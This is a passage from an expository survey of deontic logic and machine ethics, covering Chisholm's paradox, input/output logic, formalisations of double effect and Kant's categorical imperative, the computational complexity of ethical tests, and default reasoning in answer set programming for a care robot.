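2. He goes and doesn't tell them.
3. He stays at home and doesn't tell them.
4. He stays at home and tells them.

In the best world overall, Jones goes, so O*g* is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(*t* | *g*) is true. In the best world where he stays at home, he keeps quiet, so O(¬*t* | ¬*g*) is true. These sentences are consistent with his staying at home, and none is redundant. Jones also has no duty to burn down the barn if he stays at home, as long as the barn is still standing in the best world where he does so.

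However, Jones can't infer "don't tell them" from "given that you stay, don't tell them" and "you are staying". An unconditional duty depends on the best worlds overall, and in those he both goes and tells them he is coming. So under this logic he still has a duty to announce a visit he isn't going to make.

The missing step is factual detachment, which derives a duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition holds. Deontic detachment derives a duty from a conditional duty and the fact that its condition *ought* to hold. Both rules look reasonable, but using both without restriction gives Jones conflicting duties. He has a duty to keep quiet by factual detachment and a duty to tell by deontic detachment.

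Some logicians keep factual detachment because people need guidance for the situation they are actually in. An example published by James Forrester in 1984 makes factual detachment harder to accept. Suppose that Doe is going to kill his mother, and that if he does, he ought to do it gently. Factual detachment then gives him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could choose not to kill her.

A common compromise allows factual detachment only once nobody can change the condition. While Jones can still catch the bus, he ought to go and ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. After the last bus has left, he ought not to tell them he is coming.

 

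The compromise requires an agent to work out what it can still change. An agent that treated its own future misconduct as settled could excuse itself from almost any duty.

Someone also has to rank the worlds. Twenty yes-or-no facts distinguish over a million possible worlds, so in practice a designer would have to generate the ranking from a shorter list of rules or values.

### Conflicting duties and Chellas's weaker logic

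Suppose you promise Jones that you will meet him now, and promise Smith that you won't meet Jones. You seem to have two duties, O*j* and O¬*j*, but axiom D rules out having both. One response is that SDL covers only the duties that remain after you have weighed everything. If your child is choking, for example, your duty to get to the hospital overrides your duty to turn up for lunch. SDL then doesn't help with the weighing, which is left to the rules with exceptions discussed next.

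Deleting axiom D makes things worse, because two conflicting promises would then oblige you to do everything, including burning down the barn. Logicians call this deontic explosion. "If you don't meet Jones, then if you meet Jones, *q*" is a theorem for any *q*. By inheritance, O¬*j* therefore implies O(*j* → *q*). Axiom K and O*j* then give O*q*.

Brian Chellas's minimal deontic logic, which he developed in the 1970s, blocks the explosion by giving up K and aggregation. Each world has a list of the propositions that ought to be true, instead of a set of ideal worlds, and O*p* is true if *p* is on the list. The list can include both "you meet Jones" and "you don't meet Jones", but not "you meet Jones and don't meet him", because the logic still excludes duties to do the impossible.

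Without K, an agent also loses inferences that it needs. Suppose that, besides your conflicting promises, you ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if you visit him. Neither duty involves Jones, yet you can no longer conclude that you ought to give Tom the letter. Dropping K also makes Chisholm's sentences consistent, because step 5 of the derivation fails. Ross's paradox remains, because the logic keeps inheritance.

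A natural repair, which goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is to combine duties only when they can be fulfilled together. A robot that ought to call the doctor or the nurse, and ought not to call the nurse, could then conclude that it ought to call the doctor. But the explosion can still return. From O*j*, inheritance gives O(*j* ∨ *q*). That is compatible with O¬*j*, and the two together give O*q*. Van der Torre and Tan solve this by having an agent combine duties first and weaken them only afterwards. This keeps the inference about the doctor and blocks the inference to O*q*.

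### Norms and statements about norms

So far, every duty has been a formula that is true or false. But a command like "Leave the room!" is neither, and many philosophers think the same of norms in general. If they are right, and logic studies how the truth of some sentences guarantees the truth of others, there can't be a logic of norms. Jørgensen's dilemma is that this conclusion conflicts with how some norms seem to follow from others.

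The usual solution is to distinguish a norm from a normative proposition, which is a statement that a norm is in force or requires something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is "You may park here for one hour". An official who says this may be creating a norm by granting permission, while a passer-by who says the same thing is reporting the local parking rules and could be wrong.

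Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, applies the distinction to deontic logic. A formula such as O*p* expresses a normative proposition relative to some code, and the norms are the conditional rules in that code from which people infer duties.

On this view, an agent stores mainly norms as its moral knowledge. The care robot stores the rule about refusals and serious harm. From that rule and its beliefs about the patient, it derives the normative proposition that, under the hospital's code, it ought to tell the nurse. A noncognitivist can use the stored rules without treating them as true, because only the statement about what they require has to be true.

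An agent can also store normative propositions among its factual beliefs. For example, Robin Hood's rule about generosity to the poor is a norm he applies, while his belief that Little John has the same rule is a normative proposition, which may be false.

The distinction also exposes a gap in SDL's account of permission. Under SDL's definition, anything a code doesn't forbid is permitted. A hospital's code might not mention whether the robot may record conversations, and SDL would then treat recording the same as if the code explicitly permitted it. Broersen and colleagues note that researchers now treat explicit permission as a separate notion.

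### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre designed input/output logic, first published in 2000, to reason with norms without treating them as true or false. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, explain how it works. A norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), meaning "if *a*, then *x* ought to be the case". Given a set of norms *G* and a set of facts *A*, the simplest version has three steps:

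1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Find each norm whose condition is among the results, and collect what it requires.
3. Work out everything that follows from those requirements.

In symbols, the output is Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*))), where Cn stands for "everything that follows from". A statement O*x* is true if *x* is in the output.

Because a pair isn't a sentence, a false condition can't make it true. If Jones stays at home, a norm about what to do when he goes produces no obligation.

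Chisholm's norms are (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The first norm requires Jones to go, which is incompatible with the fact that he doesn't (¬*g*). Input/output logic handles this by using the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here there is only one such set, which leaves out the first norm, and its output is that Jones ought not to tell his neighbours. No norm is redundant, since removing any of them changes the output for some set of facts.

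However, the output no longer includes the duty to go, so it doesn't show that Jones has violated that duty. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. A robot that has to report its failures would need to keep a separate record of what its norms required before it left any of them out.

Designers also have to decide whether the output of one norm can trigger another. In an example from Makinson, one norm says that if a page has a certain text area, the main text must be in 12-point type, and another says that if the main text is in 12-point type, the references must be in 10-point. An author who knows the text area should be able to work out both sizes. But suppose that John owes Peter $1,000 and so ought to pay him, and that Peter ought to write a receipt if John pays. Peter shouldn't conclude that he already owes John a receipt, because John may never pay. Chaining norms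 works when one agent is responsible for every step and timing doesn't matter, but is doubtful otherwise.

Input/output logic also represents duties only as outputs, so it is unclear how to put them inside other statements. SDL combines easily with a belief operator, as in B¬O*n*, "the robot believes that it has no duty to tell the nurse". Input/output logic has no obvious equivalent, which is a serious drawback for an agent that must reason about what others think they ought to do.

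Two papers continue the work on Chisholm's paradox. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses default rules, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes duties as constraints in answer set programming.

### Duties that begin and end

None of these systems, in the forms above, describes how an agent's own actions change its duties. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) addresses this with the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. As in SDL, something is obligatory in a situation if it is true in every situation linked to that one as acceptable, but here each action can change the links.

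Their example is an agent that looks after a door. At the start, the door is locked and the agent has no duties.

| Time | Action | Duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Walk to the door | None |
| 30 | Unlock the door | Get the door locked |
| 40 | Lock the door | Notify the manager |
| 50 | Notify the manager | None |

Unlocking the door is an obligation-producing action. Locking it ends one duty and creates another, while notifying the manager only ends one. Walking does neither, so if the agent walked away at time 35, it would still have a duty to get the door locked.

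That last point takes some work to formalise, because a programmer doesn't want to list, for every action, all the duties it leaves unchanged. This is a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty of stating compactly what an action doesn't change. Kalala and colleagues deal with it through a single axiom that determines the links after any action. They state a theorem that an obligation-producing action creates its duty, and that the duty persists until an action brings about what the duty requires.

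The system doesn't yet cover violations. If the agent unlocks the door and leaves it open all night, it still has a duty to lock the door in the morning, but no new duty to warn anyone that the building was open. Kalala and colleagues plan to add markers for violations and the secondary duties they trigger, which will raise Chisholm's problem again.

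## Encoding ethical theories: consequences, double effect and Kant

The duties in the door example come from a list of particular acts, such as unlocking the door, but an ethical theory has no such list. Utilitarianism requires whichever act does the most good, and the doctrine of double effect rules out using harm as a means to a good end. A program that applies either one must work out what each available act would cause, then check the result against a formula that expresses the theory.

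Cointe and colleagues left double effect as an unspecified function in their example of the householder and the killer. Other researchers have written out that doctrine, and parts of Kant's ethics, in enough detail for a computer to run.

### Describing what acts cause

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logical language for describing how events change the world. Facts that can change over time are called fluents. An event can initiate a fluent (make it true) or terminate it (make it false), and a fluent normally keeps its value until an event changes it.

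*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) uses the event calculus to model the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway train is heading for five workers. In one version, the agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the agent can stop the train by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker. Most people think diverting the train is acceptable and pushing the onlooker isn't.

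The program contains both versions in a single scene. It represents the agent's acts and also automatic events, which happen whenever their conditions hold. For example, a train moves to the next section of track, and if people are there, it crashes into them and stops. If the agent throws the switch at time 0, the train moves along the side track section by section and kills the person there at time 4.

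An event is a consequence of an act if an unbroken chain of effects and conditions leads from the act to the event. An act prevents an event if it removes a condition the event needed, the event's other conditions hold, and the event never happens. Under these definitions, throwing the switch causes one crash and prevents another.

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library for robots, uses causal models without a clock. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, explain them with a reading lamp:

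lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken

canRead := lightOn

Each equation determines one consequence. To test whether pressing the switch caused the agent to be able to read, the program sets "press" to false and recalculates. In that case the agent cannot read, so pressing was a but-for cause. The model also lists the goals of each act, the people who matter morally, and which acts and consequences help or harm them.

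This is enough to separate means from side effects. The light is a means to reading, because without it the agent couldn't read. If the light also wakes somebody up, waking them is a side effect, because the agent could read just as well if they stayed asleep.

### The trolley and the footbridge

An act-utilitarian test permits an act if no available alternative has a higher total value. If each death counts as −1, doing nothing scores −5, while diverting the train and pushing the onlooker each score −1. The test therefore permits either of these two acts but forbids doing nothing.

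*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) includes such a test. Its published rule adds up only the events that an act causes, which leaves out a crash that the act prevents. A programmer would therefore have to enter the workers' survival as a separate event. Otherwise doing nothing would score 0, higher than throwing the switch.

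*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check. In the simplified version below, Γ is the agent's background information, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "doesn't prove". α is the act, *g* is a good effect, *b* is a bad one, I means "the agent intends that" and *b* ▷ *g* means "*b* is a means to *g*".

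| Condition | In symbols | Divert | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act isn't forbidden in itself | Γ ⊬ O¬α | holds | holds |
| Its net benefit exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ benefit(α) > γ | holds | holds |
| The agent intends some good effect | Γ ⊢ I*g*, for some *g* | holds | holds |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ I*b*, for every *b* | holds | holds |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(*b* ▷ *g*), for every *b* and *g* | holds | fails |

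To test whether a bad effect is a means, the program deletes every statement about the things involved in it and checks whether the good effect still comes about. The diverted train still misses the workers when the person on the side track is deleted, but nothing stops the train when the onlooker is deleted, so only the harm to the onlooker counts as a means. This version has two people on the main track and a threshold of 0.5. Checking both cases takes a few seconds.

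Changing the inputs can change either theory's verdict. If there is one person on the main track and five on the side track, diverting the train fails both tests. Now suppose the agent could stop the train by rolling a boulder off the bridge, and the boulder would crush the onlooker on its way down. This would cause as many deaths as pushing the onlooker, so the utilitarian verdict stays the same. But double effect now permits the act, because the boulder would stop the train whether or not the onlooker was there.

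The doctrine of double effect also depends on the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill the dog, so only the other complies with the doctrine. The test therefore needs access to an agent's intentions, which are hard to observe from outside.

### How the two double-effect programs differ

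Berreby and colleagues equate using an event as a means with intending it, so on their account someone who pushes the onlooker intends the onlooker's death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat means and intention as separate conditions. Their agent starts with a duty to save the people on the main track, and the program derives an intention to save them from that duty. It derives no intention to kill anyone, even in the footbridge case.

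This difference would matter under the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. Without its last condition, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program would permit the agent to push the onlooker. Berreby and colleagues' program has no separate record of intentions, so it would need an extension to represent this doctrine, which they say they want to add.

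The 2015 program also has gaps, because two of its four rules against using bad means can never apply. These two cover acts that prevent a good event, and they require the prevented event to then cause or prevent something else. By the program's definitions, an event that doesn't happen can do neither. The other two rules cover acts that cause a bad event, which then causes a good event or prevents another bad one.

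The program also permits some pointless killings. If the main track is empty, pushing the onlooker in front of the train kills one person and saves nobody. The program treats pushing as neutral in itself, so the rule against acts that are bad in themselves doesn't prohibit this. The other rules don't either, because they apply only to acts with some good effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold would prohibit such a push. In their 2017 paper, Berreby and colleagues recommend combining double effect with a separate principle against purely harmful acts.

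Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that logic programs such as the 2015 one can't represent beliefs and intentions properly. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. In ordinary first-order logic, a program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent does know this, which is a contradiction. Their language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention that block the replacement.

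Causation is also in dispute. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) objects that the 2015 version of the event calculus can't handle moral responsibility adequately because it can't express counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened otherwise. Berreby and colleagues had deliberately avoided defining causes by counterfactuals, because an event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, for example, her throw caused the break even if Billy would have broken the bottle had she not thrown.

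HERA's but-for test gets such cases wrong, as Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison anyway, the shot doesn't count as a cause of his death. But prevention is hard to describe without considering what would otherwise have happened, and even the 2015 program compares actual events with possible ones to do so. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia later bring counterfactuals into their account of causation in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018).

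### Kant on treating people merely as means

Immanuel Kant gave several formulations of his basic moral principle, the categorical imperative. One of them requires us never to treat anybody merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Lindner and Bentzen turn this into a test on a causal model. An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. They give two definitions of treating someone as a means:

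- **Reading 1:** the person is affected by something that the act brings about and that in turn causes one of its goals.
- **Reading 2:** the person is affected by anything that the act brings about.

The act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. In symbols, Means(*p*) → End(*p*) for every person *p*.

In the trolley case, the goal of throwing the switch is for the five workers to survive. Under reading 1, the person on the side track isn't a means, because the five would survive even if that person did too. Under reading 2, that person is a means and no goal of the act benefits them, so the agent may not throw the switch. Lindner and Bentzen don't analyze the footbridge case, but their definitions give a clear answer. The onlooker's collision with the train saves the workers, and no goal benefits the onlooker, so the agent may not push the onlooker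 under either reading.

| Test | Divert the train | Push the onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | permissible | permissible |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible |
| Kant, reading 1 | permissible | impermissible |
| Kant, reading 2 | impermissible | impermissible |

The Kantian test on reading 1 resembles double effect, but it can forbid acts that harm nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia, and Alice's happiness isn't one of his goals. The act is impermissible because he uses Alice as a means without treating her as an end. It becomes permissible if he adds her happiness to his goals. Utilitarianism and double effect would permit the flowers in both cases.

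The test is very demanding. A taxi passenger's goals must include the driver's earnings, and the goals of someone defending themselves against a murderer must include keeping the murderer out of jail. The test is also lenient in one respect, because goals are easy to add. Bob does the same thing with the same results in both versions of the story, and a designer could make many acts permissible by adding everyone's benefit to the robot's goals.

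Lindner and Bentzen also model Kant's false promise example. Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it. He uses her to get the money, and his goal harms her, so the act is impermissible.

A stranger who lets Alice drown passes the basic test, since he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires the agent to choose, among the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people, so the stranger must rescue her. They couldn't handle Kant's remaining example, a man who wastes his talents. Being lazy and becoming an artist both benefit him, and the model doesn't represent why Kant thought the man had a duty to develop his abilities.

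### Hooker and Kim's test propositions

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim start from the reasons for an act. They define an action plan as an act together with the conditions that the agent takes to justify it. Applying ethical principles to a plan produces test propositions, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. Whether they are true is an empirical question. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) applies this approach to AI.

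Their generalization principle resembles Kant's requirement that an agent be able to will its principle as a universal law. For an agent *a* with reasons *C* and act *A*, the test proposition is:

◇ₐP(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*))

Here ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that" and ⇒ₓ means "*x* takes this as justifying". So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt its plan while its own reasons still apply and it carries out the plan.

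Suppose I steal a watch from a shop display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would tighten security and my plan would fail because I could no longer get away with it. The same principle would rule out an ambulance using its siren on every trip just to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens.

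Researchers could check these claims by asking shop owners and drivers what they would do. Their answers would supply only facts, since the "ought" comes from the principle. Kim and colleagues present this as a way to use machine learning without committing the fallacy of inferring how people ought to behave from how they do.

A second principle requires an act to produce at least as much expected benefit as any other ethical option, so whether a plan is right can depend on local facts. In some countries, drivers expect cars from side streets to pull straight into traffic, and make room for them. Elsewhere, a self-driving car that did this could cause an accident, so it should wait for a gap.

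A third principle, respect for autonomy, prohibits plans that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. It allows a bystander to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car the pedestrian hasn't noticed. The pedestrian planned to cross if no car was coming, so the bystander doesn't interfere with that plan.

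Kim and colleagues apply this principle to a driver who sees a pedestrian dash into the road while another car follows close behind. Braking passes because it is possible that it won't cause a crash, while carrying on fails because it is sure to hit the pedestrian. Only one option is left, so the driver should brake, and there is no need to compare the benefits. This seems right here, but possibility is too weak a standard for decisions about risk, because the test would give the same answer if braking were 99% likely to kill a family in the car behind.

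### Olson's logic of universal laws

Olson formalizes the universal-law formulation more directly. A program takes a maxim of the form "I will do this act for this purpose", replaces the particular people in it with variables to get a universal law, and assumes that the agent wills both the law and the maxim. If this leads to a contradiction, the maxim is impermissible. Olson looks for practical contradictions, which arise when an act would no longer achieve its purpose if everybody with that purpose did the same.

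In the first case, Karli wants to make a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise.
2. Somebody else wants travel money, so somebody makes a false promise in that world.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
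4. A promise gets Karli the money only if Jan believes it, so her promise won't get her the money.
5. By acting on her maxim, Karli also wills that her promise does get her the money, which contradicts step 4.

Each proof depends on background facts that contain no moral terms:

| Karli's maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money; a promise works only if the other person believes it; people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | Her promise does and doesn't get her the money |
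| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants to be hired over her; murder secures the job only if nobody murders her | The murder does and doesn't secure the job |
| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without help from someone else | She is and isn't alive |

The third proof also uses a general rule that an agent has to be alive to will anything. The contradiction in this proof concerns something that all willing requires, so Olson's logic classifies the resulting duty as imperfect. Karli has to help somebody at some point, but she can choose whom and when. Her duties not to make false promises or murder rivals are perfect, meaning they allow no such choice.

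Including the purpose lets the logic distinguish acts that look alike. Karli may not cut Jan with a knife to get a job, but a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save her life, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this. This avoids having to add an exception for surgery to a rule against harm.

The verdicts are very sensitive to the background facts, though these may not be moral ones. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional breaches, but the logic can't express this because it has "all" and "some" but not "most". If even one person has made a false promise, the facts in the table imply that nobody believes promises and that promising never gets anyone travel money, so honest borrowing fails the test as well.

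The murder proof depends on Karli's wish to keep the job. If she only wanted Jan dead, nothing in the listed facts would make the murder ineffective. A program would need more facts to classify the murder as wrong, and whoever supplied them would presumably already know which answer they wanted.

### Does the formula express the theory?

A program can apply a formula correctly even though the formula misrepresents the ethical theory. Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework includes a version of Kant's rule about means that prohibits an act if it leads to any event that involves people and isn't one of the act's aims. In their example, a doctor's aim is to cure patients. Patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged also count as "involved", so the rule would prohibit a harmless drug that cured 99 people and did nothing for one, which Kant surely would not have prohibited.

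Small errors in a formula also matter. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's printed formula for "the act isn't forbidden" has one negation sign too many, so read literally, it permits acts that the agent can prove are forbidden. Their explanation in words makes the intended meaning clear, but a program uses only the formula. Machine-checked proofs can expose some errors of this kind.

Lindner and Bentzen reply that they want a test precise enough to guide a machine and faithful to what they take to be Kant's central ideas, and that they aren't trying to interpret him correctly. This is a fair aim, but it means that Kant's arguments don't automatically support the test. Someone has to defend it on its own merits, for instance by showing that it gives plausible answers in new cases.

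Even a perfect translation might express a mistaken theory. In a doctoral dissertation, Markoč (2016) argues that an agent's intentions may show what kind of person they are, or whether they deserve blame, but never make an act permissible or impermissible. If he is right, double effect is false.

### Moral choices in the causal description

Berreby and colleagues criticise an earlier trolley program because its programmers had specified by hand which killings were intentional, so the program only had to look up the label. Their own programs describe events without moral terms and add the ethical rules as a separate layer.

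This is an improvement, but the verdict still depends partly on how they choose to describe the act. They enter the footbridge act as "push", which they regard as morally neutral in itself. If they had entered it as "kill the onlooker", it would have failed the first condition of double effect, and the causal reasoning would have made no difference. Olson raises the same problem with a murderer whose maxim is to "destroy a collection of cells", and accepts that people may need moral judgment to describe acts properly.

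Lindner and Bentzen's model of suicide is another example. Bob is in pain and wants relief, but the model gives his goal as "dead" and counts death as neither good nor bad for him. The test therefore finds the act impermissible. A modeller who gave his goal as relief from pain, and counted relief as good for him, would get the opposite verdict from the same formula. This is a serious weakness, because people who disagree about suicide disagree partly about which of these descriptions is right. Olson similarly objects that the test relies on an informal and subjective notion of being affected.

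What counts as good is a further choice. In the 2017 paper's main example, a doctor has three experimental treatments, each for 100 patients:

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Total if good means helping | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Total if good means respecting the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If what matters is helping, the totals are cures minus deaths, and act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. If what matters is respecting the right to life, each unchanged patient also counts as a good result, since the treatment didn't violate their right, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. Double effect permits Beta on both accounts and Alpha on the second. It rejects Gamma on both because 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients it kills.

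The usual reply is that a formal model at least makes these choices visible. Someone who objects to Gamma can identify the line they think is wrong, such as the one that counts a cure as good or the one that makes the transplants depend on the deaths. This helps only if someone checks the model and its output. For example, the published output of the 2015 trolley program has the train on both tracks at time 1, though this doesn't affect the verdict.

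### How much computation the tests need

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks how the work grows as a moral problem gets bigger. Suppose that an agent could look up the exact value of any outcome. Finding the best single act would be easy, since twice as many acts would take only twice as long. Finding the best combination of acts is much harder, because acts can interact. With *n* acts there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and far more if the order matters:

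| Available acts | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A real agent also has to predict the outcomes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events make others more or less likely. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Even approximating them is NP-hard in general.

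Tests of values and duties can also be hard to compute. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) treats a planning problem as a moral conflict if no plan satisfies all of the agent's values. Checking for such a conflict is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and it may not be solvable in a reasonable time. Planning problems like these matter for other ethical theories too, because Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, show how to extend ethical principles from single acts to plans.

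Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic has a stricter limit because first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from some premises. They hope to manage by reusing common patterns of proof, and point out that people who verify software face the same limit and still get useful results. A follow-up paper, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019), argues that ethical reasoning makes unusual demands on theorem provers and sketches an algorithm for some of them. HERA avoids undecidability because its models are finite and contain no causal loops, but it is less expressive, since its language has no operators for what an agent believes or knows.

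Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible follows if "perfect" means finding the best option in every possible situation. But the results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case, and some practical problems are small. A care robot that can accept a refusal, ask again later or tell a nurse has only seven combinations of these actions to compare, or fifteen if order matters. Restrictions can also make prediction easier. For example, exact calculation is fast in a network where each event depends only on the one before it.

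But a restricted model may leave out something important. A robot that treats the patient's refusal, her illness and her other medicines as a simple chain can calculate quickly but may miss an interaction between two drugs.

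## Exceptions, conflicting reasons and judgments that can be withdrawn

Most moral rules have exceptions, and an agent may reach a verdict before it learns that one applies. A care robot might accept a patient's refusal to take a pill and then find out that the pill is her heart medicine. It should then withdraw its verdict, even though the patient did refuse and the rule about refusals has not changed.

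Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, ψ ⊢ φ for any ψ. If "accept the refusal" follows from the refusal and the rule, it still follows no matter what the robot later learns about the pill. Adding a second rule for dangerous cases would leave that duty in place and give the robot another duty incompatible with it.

A designer could write the exception into the rule, so that the robot accepts a refusal if missing the dose does no serious harm. But then the robot would have to prove that there is no serious harm before using the rule. It would also have to prove that the patient heard the question, isn't delirious and didn't mean a different pill, so the rule would hardly ever apply.

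### Default rules and answer set programming

In a non-monotonic logic, new information can remove a conclusion. One of the best known is Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, which *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) uses to settle conflicts between norms. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent:

refuses : ¬harm / accept

Once the robot has established that the patient refuses, it may conclude "accept" if ¬harm is consistent with what it believes, even if it hasn't proved ¬harm.

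The order in which an agent applies defaults can change its conclusions. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, whichever default the agent applies first blocks the other. Logicians call each possible set of conclusions an extension.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that non-monotonic logics suit ethics because ethical rules are default rules. Much of the work they review uses answer set programming, including the Robin Hood program. Here is a small program for the care robot, with a duty, an exception and an exception to the exception:

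```
accept_refusal  :- refuses, not tell_nurse.
tell_nurse      :- refuses, serious_harm, not informed_choice.
informed_choice :- doctor_confirmed.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The word "not" stands for negation as failure, so "not tell_nurse" holds if the program cannot derive "tell_nurse". The last fact, "doctor_confirmed", means that a doctor has confirmed that the patient understands the risk and has decided to stop taking the medicine.

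Suppose the facts reach the robot one at a time:

| New fact | What the program derives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient refuses | accept_refusal | Accept the refusal |
| Missing the dose does serious harm | tell_nurse | Tell the nurse |
| The doctor has confirmed her choice | informed_choice, accept_refusal | Accept the refusal |

The robot withdraws a verdict twice without any change to its rules.

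A solver finds these results by testing candidate sets of statements. To test a set, it deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The set is an answer set if the facts and remaining rules yield exactly its members. For example, after the second fact is added, the solver might test the set containing both facts and "tell_nurse". It deletes the first rule because "tell_nurse" is in the set. The second rule then yields "tell_nurse", so the set passes. If the set contained "accept_refusal" instead, it would fail, because the second rule would still yield "tell_nurse", which isn't in the set.

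This program has one answer set at each stage, but other programs have several or none. If the second rule were "tell the nurse if she refuses and you don't accept the refusal", telling and accepting would each block the other, so the program would have two answer sets.

### The closed-world assumption

Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats anything it can't derive as false. This works well for a train timetable, since a train that isn't listed probably doesn't exist, but it works less well for medical records because they are less complete.

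Suppose the prescription list fails to load on the morning the patient refuses her heart medicine. The robot's only fact is that she refuses. It can't derive "serious_harm", so it accepts the refusal and tells nobody, as it would if the list had shown that the pill was a vitamin. The patient misses a dose she needs, although every rule in the program is sensible and the solver made no mistake.

Answer set programming has a second kind of negation that helps here. Whereas "not serious_harm" means that the program can't derive serious harm, "-serious_harm" means that it can derive that there is none. The designer could replace the second rule with this one:

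```
tell_nurse :- refuses, not -serious_harm, not informed_choice.
```

Now the robot tells the nurse about a missed dose unless it has positive information that missing it is harmless or that the patient made an informed choice. The drawback is that it will also bother the nurse about every missed vitamin it can't identify.

The new rule still treats a missing doctor's note as if the doctor had never confirmed anything. But that mistake leads to an unnecessary conversation with a nurse, while the earlier one could kill the patient. So designers who choose which unknown facts count as false are also choosing which mistakes the robot will make, and they need moral judgment to choose well.

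The same issue can arise outside logic programming. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for double effect, an act meets the first condition if the prover can't prove that it is forbidden. An act could therefore meet that condition because somebody forgot to enter the prohibition.

### Horty's account of reasons

The robot's programmer decided in advance which rules override which. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty used default logic to build a general account of how reasons support conclusions and conflict with one another.

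*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) gives this example. You have promised to meet Emma for lunch, but on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal, and you can't both rescue him and meet her. One default makes your promise a reason to meet Emma. Another, with higher priority, makes Max's danger a reason to rescue him.

Horty's theory takes a set of defaults that an agent might act on and asks three things about each default:

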